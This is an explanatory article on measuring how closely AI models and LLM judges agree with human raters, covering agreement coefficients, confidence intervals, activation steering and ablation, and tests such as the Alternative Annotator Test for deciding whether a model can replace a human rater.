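# Measuring agreement between AI outputs and human judgements, and testing whether an intervention changes it

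## What is compared with what

Much of the work that language models and other AI systems now do is judging, such as grading essays, flagging posts, ranking search results and picking the better of two answers. They also write text that people then judge. In either case, researchers measure how closely the system matches what people think with an agreement figure, a number computed over a set of examples. When somebody changes the system, researchers may also ask whether the figure moved and whether the change caused it to move. This matters a great deal in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a model, because researchers there can edit a model's internal numbers while it runs.

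Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 68 English sentences, each describing something a person did, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowded venue. They recruited people online to score the sentences for moral goodness from −10 to +10, and averaged about 41 scores per sentence. They then put the same question, in nearly the same words, to a range of language models. This gives two columns of 68 numbers for each model, one of average human scores and one of the model's scores. The match between them before the model is altered is the baseline. Next they deliberately altered the inner workings of some of the models, which is called an intervention, and asked again to get a third column. Most of the difficulties of the subject already arise in comparing these three columns.

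### Three measurements under one name

The word "agreement" covers three different measurements, and an intervention does something different in each.

For the 68 sentences, researchers compare a model's own judgements with people's. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison with another task. Given three out of 46 roundish objects, people and models chose which of two was more like the third, in size or in kind. In such comparisons, researchers collect the human judgements once, and the intervention can change only the model's answers.

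When people assess what a model has written, there is no second set of judgements to compare with theirs. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a small model, GPT-2, answer 100 questions three times each, and nine people scored every one of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Those scores are the result, and "agreement with humans" means something closer to approval. After an intervention the model writes new responses, and the old scores don't apply to them. The new responses need a new round of scoring, perhaps by different people, so the way people score can change as well.

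Because that is expensive, researchers often use a machine judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of people. The last of the three measurements is how closely the judge's scores match people's scores of the same outputs. Tiwari found that scores from LLaMA-3-8B correlated with the average human score at 0.275, and scores from Qwen2.5-7B at 0.340. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no such relation.) An intervention can change either the judge or the model that wrote the responses. If a researcher edits the judge, the responses and the human scores stay fixed, and the comparison works like the one with the 68 sentences. If the researcher edits the model that wrote the responses, the same judge scores different texts, and its scores may match people's less closely on the new texts than on the old ones.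 A rise in the judge's average score could then mean that the responses are better or that they have faults the judge misses.

So a claim that some intervention "improved agreement with humans" is hard to assess until one knows who judged what.

### Items, raters and scales

An item is one thing to judge, such as a sentence, a response or a pair of responses. A rater is a person who judges items. Researchers can easily misidentify the item. Cho and colleagues built 68 sentences from 17 actions, writing each action in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and meant all four to keep the same meaning. Raters gave 5.35 for moral goodness to the clean sentence about testifying against corruption despite threats to one's family. They gave 2.09 to the most garbled version, "I testify corruptions despite threating my family since yesterday." Read literally, the garbled version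 says the narrator is making the threats, so the two versions are different items for the rater.

Judgements also come on different scales. A binary scale has two values, such as acceptable and unacceptable. In a pairwise judgement, the rater picks one of two things, such as the better of two chatbot replies. An ordinal scale has ordered steps of unknown size. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people read 40 newspaper articles and rated how each article portrayed a political challenger: sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or likely winner (3). The step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. On a continuous scale, such as a slider from −10 to +10, the analyst assumes that equal distances represent equal differences.

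The choice of scale changes the measured agreement even when the data stay the same. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff computed Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, and got 0.76 when they treated the four marks as ordered but 0.48 when they treated them as unrelated labels. Most disagreements were between neighbouring marks, which count as small disagreements if the marks are ordered and as full disagreements if they are not.

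Comparing a model with people also requires a single human answer per item, called the reference label. This is usually the raters' average for numbers and the majority choice for categories. The label doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. An average of zero on the moral scale could come from 41 people who all chose zero, or from 20 who chose +10, 20 who chose −10 and one who chose zero. A model that answers "zero" matches the label equally well in both cases.

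### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

A system can give the same answer every time and still differ widely from human judgements. NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the US standards agency, defines repeatability as the closeness of successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions. The two judges in Tiwari's experiment were highly repeatable, but their scores had low correlations with people's, as reported above. Over three runs, LLaMA gave identical scores to 97.3% of the responses and Qwen to 92.3%. Other judges are less repeatable. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most repeatable model tested on the MTBench benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

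NIST also separates random error, which varies between repetitions of a measurement, from systematic error, which remains when the measurement is repeated. On average, LLaMA scored the responses 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen scored them nearly 10 points higher. Averaging over more runs would reduce the random error but not these differences.

"Agreement" can mean two things. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for the degree to which scores are identical, and uses "reliability" for a measurement's ability to tell one thing from another. If a model rates every sentence exactly three points above the human average, its scores never match the human averages, but they correlate perfectly with those averages and put all 68 sentences in the same order. Whether this is a good match depends on whether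 people will use the scores themselves or only the ranking.

Correctness means matching the facts, and human judgements are not always the best guide to them. Studdiford and colleagues could check judgements of size against the diameters of their 46 objects. Some ways of directing a model brought it to human-level accuracy, but the overall pattern of its similarity judgements still matched the human pattern poorly, especially for size. Cho and colleagues also collected grammar ratings for their 68 sentences. Their answer key counts one error in "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients", but raters gave it 8.56 out of 10, slightly more than the version with "sold", which the key counts as error-free. The sentence is good English, yet a model that agreed with the raters would be wrong by the key. Moral goodness has no answer key that everybody accepts, so a closer match with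 the raters does not by itself make a model more correct.

### How much a figure could vary by chance

Suppose a model labels each of the 68 sentences acceptable or unacceptable and matches the reference label on 51 of them, or 75%. Nobody cares about those particular sentences. They stand in for all the similar sentences that the researchers might have written, and another 68 might have given 70% or 81%. The gap between the figure from a sample and the figure for everything the sample stands for is sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions in this way, as random draws from a larger population that nobody sees. The typical size of the gap, the standard error, then depends on the share of matches p and the number of items n:

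SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.75 and n = 68, the standard error is 0.053, or about five percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p, from 65% to 85%.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but the four versions of each action are not. If all four versions always succeeded or failed together, the 68 sentences would carry no more information than 17, and the interval would run from 54% to 96%. The correct interval is presumably narrower than that but wider than the one the formula gives.

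The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to produce the interval. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the 95% applies to the long run of intervals and not to any single one.

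If someone alters the model and matches rise from 51 to 56 of the 68 items (82%), a p-value can help assess the change. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, assuming that the alteration made no difference (the null hypothesis) and that the calculation's other assumptions hold. If p is 0.03, three in a hundred repetitions would show such a difference under those assumptions. This does not mean there is a 3% chance that the alteration made no difference, because the calculation already assumes that it made none. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a small p-value can also come from a broken assumption, for instance when researchers try many alterations and report only the one with the smallest p. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if p is 0.05 or less. A larger p-value does not show that the alteration had no effect, and a test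 on 68 items can easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points.

Experts make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

A share of matches has a simple formula for its confidence interval. Many other agreement figures have none, or only a rough one, so researchers use the bootstrap. With a set of 68 sentences, they draw one at random, record its human average and the model's rating, put it back, and repeat until they have 68 records. Some sentences are drawn two or three times, and a little over a third are not drawn at all. They compute the agreement figure from these records and repeat the whole process several thousand times.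 The spread of the results shows how much the figure depends on which items happened to be in the set, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them serves as a confidence interval. Tiwari resampled the 300 responses 5,000 times and got an interval from 0.145 to 0.405 around LLaMA's correlation of 0.275, which is wide given that the set is more than four times the size of the 68 sentences.

The bootstrap resamples items but keeps the same raters, so its interval does not reflect how the averages might differ with another 41 people. The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. For a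 share of matches, they recommend an alternative such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 64% to 84% for 51 matches out of 68. Their result does not carry over exactly to correlations, but it is a reason to distrust a narrow interval from a small set of items.

### Changing a model from the inside

The interventions of most interest here change a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the residual-stream activations. Together they form a vector h, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

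Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find one for moral goodness, Cho and colleagues took 48 sentences about admirable deeds and 48 about terrible ones, none of them among the 68. They recorded h at the last token of each sentence, averaged the two groups separately and subtracted:

d = (mean of h over good deeds) − (mean of h over bad deeds)

Dividing d by its own length gives a unit vector v. The inner product h·v (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) measures how far any text lies in that direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the groups have in common but keeps every systematic difference between them, including unwanted ones. In the researchers' printed examples, the good deeds are mostly rescues, while the bad ones include a nanobot swarm, an engineered virus and a deepfake. A direction found this way could well reflect technology as well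 as morality.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs, with a number c that sets the strength:

h′ = h + cv

Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In a toy model with two activations, h = (3, 4), and a direction v = (1, 0), steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Replacing v with −v would reverse the steering but leave the ablation unchanged, because v appears twice in the ablation formula, h − (h · v)v, and the signs cancel.

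Steering and ablation should affect an agreement figure differently. Steering moves every item the same distance along v, so it preserves the differences between items, at least at that layer. If ratings depended linearly on position along v, all 68 would rise by the same amount and their correlation with the human averages would not change. Ablation sets every item's position along v to zero, so the model loses whatever distinctions it drew from that direction. The later layers are not linear, so this is only an expectation to check.

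Published work does not always use the words in this strict sense. Cho and colleagues' ablation subtracts 2(h·v)v, which turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), so it reverses the moral component instead of removing it. They chose it because single ablation had not given reliable results in their validation tests.

Subtracting averages requires somebody to decide beforehand which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder E turns h into another list, usually much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

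‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ·L_sparse

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activations, the second is a penalty for using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the entries correspond to something a person can name. Studdiford and colleagues mention one that researchers can use to push a model's output into French, though they add that the method's practical value is disputed. To intervene, a researcher raises or lowers a single entry and decodes the result back into h, which amounts to steering along the decoder's direction for that entry. The rebuilt h never exactly matches the original, however, so substituting it can shift the model's answers slightly even when no entry has been changed.

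## How well people agree with each other, and when a model matches them

A model that matches the reference label on 72% of items may be doing badly or about as well as anyone could, depending on how often a person would match it on the same items. Interpreting a baseline therefore requires a comparison, usually with human-human agreement, meaning how closely the raters agree with one another.

*Rating Roulette* reports how often human raters and models matched the majority human vote on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which raters read two chatbots' conversations with a user and pick the better one or call a tie. Qwen 3, the best of the models compared, matched the majority 71.9% of the time on 761 items, while the human raters matched it 82.7% of the time. The gap looks much smaller on Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance matches. People scored 0.478 and Qwen 3 scored 0.426.

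Part of the explanation is that each person's own answer helped decide the majority label they were scored against. Of the 761 items, 599 had only two raters. When two raters agree, both match the majority automatically. When they disagree, there is no majority, but if a coin toss settles the label, one of them still matches it. Two raters who agree on a share a of the items therefore score a + (1 − a)/2 against their own majority, so a score of 82.7% corresponds to real agreement of only about 65%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a similar figure for a smaller set of MT-Bench items, where pairs of experts gave the same answer 66% of the time. Qwen 3's answers did not count towards the majority, so its 71.9% should be compared with the figure of about 65%, and on that comparison it does no worse than a person.

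### Which people

The level of human agreement that a model is compared against also depends on who the raters are. SummEval contains machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. *Rating Roulette* computed alpha within each group. The experts' alpha was 0.798 for consistency, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four qualities, so they agreed with one another more than the experts did on relevance.

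The crowd workers hardly agreed with the experts (alpha between the two groups was at most 0.247). The spread of the crowd's scores also barely changed from one quality to the next, which suggests that many workers gave their overall impression four times. The workers were probably agreeing with each other about something other than what the questions asked, so those figures alone are a weak reason to prefer the crowd for relevance.

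Agreement between models and people varies in the same way. Qwen 3 reached an alpha of 0.726 with the experts on consistency, while on fluency some alphas between models and people were negative. A negative alpha means that two sides disagree more than they would if their scores were shuffled at random, which suggests that they apply different standards and are not just careless. A model can therefore move closer to one group of people and further from another, so its "agreement with humans" depends on which people it is compared with.

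Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the first round of SummEval, the experts had a kappa (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.413, below the crowd's 0.492. In the second round, the experts' kappa rose to 0.713. This rise is reassuring if the experts still worked independently, but raters who see one another's scores can converge without judging any better.

### Turning many judgements into one label

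Every way of reducing several ratings to one reference label loses information. If five people rate a summary 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the majority label is 1, which doesn't show that two people thought the summary excellent. The median is also 1, and would still be 1 if the two fives were twos. The mean is 2.6, a score nobody gave, and like the averages on the moral scale, it doesn't show the split.

The full distribution (three ones, two fives) shows how the raters split but not who gave which score, so it can't show whether the same people are outvoted on item after item. This matters for offensive language, where Calderon and colleagues point out that often only one rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices the problem.

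Calderon and colleagues prove that under their scoring by exact matches, the ideal judge gives the majority answer to every item, and that under scoring by squared error, it gives the mean. This is because the majority label matches more raters than any other label, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance from the ratings. A model that always follows the consensus will therefore score higher than every actual person, since each person sometimes departs from it.

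Averaging over more raters raises the highest score a model can hope for. Treat each rating as a shared opinion of the item plus a deviation peculiar to the rater, and assume that the deviations are independent and about equally large. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, then the average of k raters correlates with the shared opinion at

√( k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) )

In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, people scored the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.41. At that level of agreement, a model that captured the raters' shared opinion perfectly would correlate at 0.64 with a single rater and at 0.88 with the average of five. It would correlate at 0.98 with the average of 41, which is roughly the number of scores behind each moral rating that Cho and colleagues collected. Another human rater would correlate at only 0.56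 with the average of five, because their scores would also reflect their own deviations from the shared opinion.

A model that correlates at 0.60 with a five-person average is only just ahead of a typical person, even though two people correlate with each other at 0.41. Researchers often compare a model's agreement with the group to the agreement between two individuals, which is less careful. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked three uses of machine judges against the majority label of five experts, with 135 items for each. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, and each fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. Those are good figures, but the comparison favours the judges somewhat, because the majority label of five experts is more stable than any one expert's label. It would have been fairer to compare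 the kappas with each expert's agreement with the majority of the others.

Averaging people's judgements does not remove the errors they share, and the same is true of repeated runs of a machine judge. If everybody prefers longer answers, the average of a thousand people's judgements will still be biased towards them.

### Mistakes, and items with two good answers

Two raters may disagree because one of them misread the item or clicked the wrong button, or because the item has more than one defensible answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the second case rating indeterminacy. They trace it to missing context, such as whether an insult was a joke between friends, and to incomplete definitions, such as what counts as toxic. It differs from disagreement between people, because one person can see a good case for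 more than one answer.

Most rating tasks force raters to pick one answer, which hides whether they would have accepted others. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater would accept as reasonable. Suppose that 50% of raters accept only "toxic" for some comment, 20% accept only "not toxic", and 30% accept either. If those 30% choose at random when forced, 65% of the answers will be "toxic". A second comment, for which 65% accept only "toxic" and 35% accept only "not toxic", gives the same result. The difference matters to a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, since 80% of raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only 65% for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, one cannot recover response sets from forced choices unless the task lets raters show that they accept both answers, for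 example with a "maybe" option and an instruction to use it whenever both are reasonable.

This can badly distort the validation of a machine judge. Suppose a judge and a group of raters would accept exactly the same answers for every comment. If the raters resolve doubtful cases to "not toxic" and the judge resolves them to "toxic", they will disagree on every doubtful comment, and the judge will score poorly. A judge that is worse at recognising toxicity but resolves doubtful cases as the raters do could score higher.

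Something like this happened when Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on toxicity ratings. Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first under forced choice, was 30% worse than Mistral Small at reproducing human decisions about which outputs were toxic. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that forced-choice validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

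The same mechanism could mislead someone who steers a model by editing its activations. If steering changes only which answers the model picks on doubtful items, forced-choice agreement will rise or fall even though the model would still accept the same answers as before.

Few benchmarks contain the data needed to tell mistakes from indeterminacy. One can ask the same person the same question twice, but *Rating Roulette* notes that existing benchmarks lack such repeated human ratings. Even with those ratings, a changed answer would not prove a mistake, because a person torn between two reasonable answers may also switch. A change in the person's response set between sittings is better evidence of a mistake, though people can also change their minds.

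### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even with a good measure of agreement, someone has to decide how closely a model must match people. The Alternative Annotator Test of Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace a human rater on a given task. It needs at least three people who have judged the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining people. Neither the omitted person nor the model helps set the standard, which avoids the problem with the MT-Bench figure.

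In an invented example, three trained students, Ana, Ben and Cara, label 100 comments as toxic or not. They all agree on 70. On the other 30, one of them is outvoted: Ana 16 times, Ben 10 times and Cara 4 times. The model's label differs from the unanimous one on 12 of the 70 comments. On the 30 split comments, it matches the majority 27 times and the outvoted person three times (Ana twice and Ben once).

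We can leave out Ana and, for each comment, compute the share of the remaining raters, Ben and Cara, whose label the model matches, and the share whose label Ana matches. Where Ben and Cara disagree, the model and Ana each match one of them, so they tie. The model does better on the 14 comments where it matches Ben and Cara but Ana does not. Ana does better on the 12 where all three people agree and the model does not. The other 74 are ties.

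The test then computes two advantage probabilities, counting ties for both. The model does at least as well as Ana on 88 of the 100 comments, so ρ(model) = 0.88, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 86, so ρ(Ana) = 0.86.

Because human ratings cost more, the test allows the model to be slightly worse. This allowance is ε, and the null hypothesis is that the model falls short by at least that much:

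ρ(model) ≤ ρ(Ana) − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The raters in the example are students, so 0.15 applies.

A paired test comes next. Each comment gets a value d, which is +1 if Ana did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. With d̄ for the mean of these values, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of comments,

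t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

For Ana, d̄ is −0.02 and s is 0.51, so t is −3.32 and the one-sided p-value is 0.0006. The researcher then repeats the procedure for Ben and Cara. For fewer than 30 items, Calderon and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which doesn't assume a normal distribution.

| Rater left out | Model better | Rater better | d̄ | p if ε = 0.15 | p if ε = 0.10 |
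|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 12 | −0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| Ben | 9 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| Cara | 4 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.31 |

Three tests give three chances of a false win, and the tests overlap because each person also serves as part of the standard for the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which for three raters are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model wins the test with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every test with a smaller p-value. With ε = 0.15, the model wins against Ana and Ben. It doesn't win against Cara, because her p-value of 0.039 is above all three limits, although it would have been significant in a single test.

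The winning rate is the share of raters the model wins against, here two out of three. The threshold is 0.5, so the model passes.

With ε = 0.10, none of the p-values is within its limit and the winning rate drops to zero, even though no label has changed. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. Almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, which is reasonable, but the justification is worth little unless the researcher gives it before seeing the results.

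A pass shows only that, for this task, using the model is a defensible alternative to recruiting another rater of the same kind. It does not carry over to other tasks, or even to other questions about the same items. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval as a whole. For images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

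Calderon and colleagues recommend ranking models by the average of their advantage probabilities. This average needs careful interpretation because ties count as successes. In the example, the model scores 0.88 against each of the three people, including Cara, who beats it three times as often as it beats her.

A related problem is that skewed labels can make a poor model look good. In SummEval, 89% of the experts' consistency ratings were 5. Mistral-v3's scores had the lowest correlation with people's on SummEval (0.12). But it also gave mostly fives on consistency, so its advantage probability there was 0.87, while other models were near 0.45. A program that always printed 5 would presumably have done well too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

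Poor raters are the hardest problem, because a model can pass merely by being less erratic than careless people. If the gap is large enough, it can pass even with ε = 0. Poor raters don't always help the model, though, because their labels also form the standard, and a noisy standard makes any difference harder to detect. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human-human agreement next to the verdict, and to lower ε and label more items when that agreement is low. They admit that the procedure can't stop someone from deliberately choosing weak raters.

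### When no two items have the same raters

Crowd workers often judge only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. The Alternative Annotator Test can't handle such data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), which shares three authors with the older test, found that 11 of its 20 datasets failed the older test's requirements. The new AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from any annotators.

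It asks whether a panel of raters still agrees about as well after the model takes one of the seats. The procedure draws a bootstrap sample of items and picks three human labels at random for each. It computes the panel's agreement, R(human), normally with Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one label per item with the model's and computes the agreement again, R(mixed). For panels of three, the default quantity of interest is

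R(mixed) − R(human) + 0.1·(1 − R(human))

The last term is the margin, the largest loss of agreement the test allows. Omar and colleagues repeat this 300 times, and the model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

This is a non-inferiority test. It assumes that the model does more damage than the margin allows unless the data show otherwise. With too few items, the model will therefore tend to fail, whereas an ordinary significance test would tend to find no significant difference.

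The margin is smaller on tasks where people agree more. On SummEval, where human agreement is 0.60, the panel's agreement may fall by 0.04. On a set of judgements about image captions, where human agreement is 0.87, it may fall by only 0.013, and the best model failed because it brought agreement down to 0.85. The margin is slightly more generous than these figures suggest, because only two of the three pairs in a panel of three include the model. If the model agrees with people less well than they agree with each other, only about two-thirds of that shortfall shows up in the panel's figure.

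Omar and colleagues tried the test on simulated data with known true labels. It passed 98% of the models that were less noisy than the simulated people when there were 200 items, and 88% when there were 100. It passed fewer than 5% of the noisier models in both cases. At the same rate of false passes, it passed more of the less noisy models than the Alternative Annotator Test did. On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or in 95 if each model could use its best prompting method.

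Real datasets rarely allow a check on whether a pass was deserved, but the image collection CIFAR-10H has correct labels that are separate from its human ratings. Its human raters were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, though naming the object in a picture depends much less on taste than most rating tasks do.

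In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's label raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. That may be right if the aim is one good label per item. But a model that always gives the consensus answer would also raise agreement, because it has no personal deviations. Such a model would remove the variation that a researcher needs to study how people differ. For that purpose, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

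A model can also pass for the whole pool of raters but match some groups within it poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when panels came from all raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only one of the four, Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Those failures may reflect a real mismatch, but smaller groups also supply fewer labels, and a non-inferiority test is harder to pass with less data.

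Very low human agreement makes a pass nearly meaningless. If people agree no better than chance, there is no agreement for the model to reduce, and the margin is at its widest. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Some of their own datasets fall well below that, including one on preferences between synthetic voices, where human agreement was 0.01. Neither this test nor the older one can detect errors that the model shares with the people.

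### Measuring distance in human standard deviations

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a simpler rule. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer, with 0, 0.5 or 1 point each. A model first had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average, and 36 did. For those models, Han and colleagues averaged the model's kappa with each of the three experts and compared it with the kappas between the experts themselves:

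z = (model's mean kappa − mean kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

Twenty-three models counted as "human-like" (z between −1 and 1) and four as "super-consistent" (z above 1).

The rule is easy to apply, and it catches a judge that ranks answers correctly but scores them all too harshly. The standard was also fairly high in this case, because the experts had completed training and a 350-item trial with a minimum accuracy of 80%, and their mean kappa was 0.801. A good z supports the claim that the model agrees with these experts about as well as they agree with each other when checking answers against a reference, which is an easier task than judging quality without one.

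A model that stays close to the consensus should agree with individual people better than they agree with each other, so being "super-consistent" is less remarkable than it sounds. For example, if raters correlate at 0.41 with each other, a perfect predictor of their shared opinion correlates at 0.64 with individual raters. Han and colleagues leave open whether these four models are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases.

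The boundaries are also fragile. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation in the formula is calculated from only three numbers. The top model (z = 1.45) and another model (z = −0.04) differ by 0.033 in kappa. Bagel-34b, with a kappa of 0.804, is classed as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with a slightly higher kappa of 0.806, is classed as human-like, because the human average in the formula varies with the model being tested.

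More seriously, the rule becomes more lenient as agreement varies more between pairs of experts. If three pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a model at 0.75 gets a z of about −3 and fails. If the kappas are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the mean is unchanged, but the same model gets about −0.6 and counts as human-like. Labelling more items would not correct this, because the standard deviation measures how much the pairs differ rather than the precision of the model's kappa.

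## Agreement coefficients for labels

Most of the comparisons with human judgements above use kappa or alpha. For yes-or-no labels, both are calculated from a small table of counts, as are raw agreement and the other common coefficients.

### From four counts to five coefficients

Suppose a group of people and a model each decide whether 100 answers meet some requirement, such as naming a source. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through these counts:

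| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of items on the diagonal: (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70.

Some of those 70 matches would occur even if the model's labels had nothing to do with the answers. People say yes to 50% of the items and the model says yes to 60%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be yes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of items and both would be no on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. With p_o for raw agreement and p_e for chance agreement,

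κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

This does not mean that the model guessed on half of the items. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, objects that p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two sets of labels are independent, and otherwise has no particular meaning. That is a good reason not to read kappa as the share of items on which nobody guessed. But p_e is still a useful benchmark, because it is the score of a program that says yes to 60% of items without looking at them.

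The phi coefficient treats the table as a correlation. It multiplies the two kinds of match, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mismatch, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1000 / 2449 = 0.408

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among any number of raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. It computes chance agreement from the pooled labels, as if all raters had the same label frequencies. Here 110 of the 200 labels are yes, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.394.

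Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement (0.30) and D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ (0.497). This gives 0.397. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for binary labels alpha always equals Fleiss' kappa plus a small correction. With N items, R raters and κ_F for Fleiss' kappa,

α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (N·R)

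With 100 items, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the correction is 0.001, so reporting both coefficients adds nothing useful. Alpha is more useful when the scale is ordered, as with the newspaper articles above, or when some labels are missing, since Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item.

Alpha approximately equals Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item with unordered categories (0.397 against 0.400 in the example). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, states that the two are equal, but Cohen's kappa keeps the two sides' label rates separate and alpha pools them, so the coefficients diverge when the rates differ.

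### Five names for one number

Papers that validate machine judges sometimes report several correlations. For binary labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews coefficient are all equal, as long as the machine judge and the human raters each use both labels.

For yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0, Pearson's correlation and Spearman's correlation both equal phi, which is also called the Matthews coefficient. Pearson's formula reduces to phi when both variables take only the values 0 and 1. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. All the no labels share one average rank and all the yes labels share a higher one, so the ranks also take only two values. Replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order does not change Pearson's correlation, so Spearman's gives the same result.

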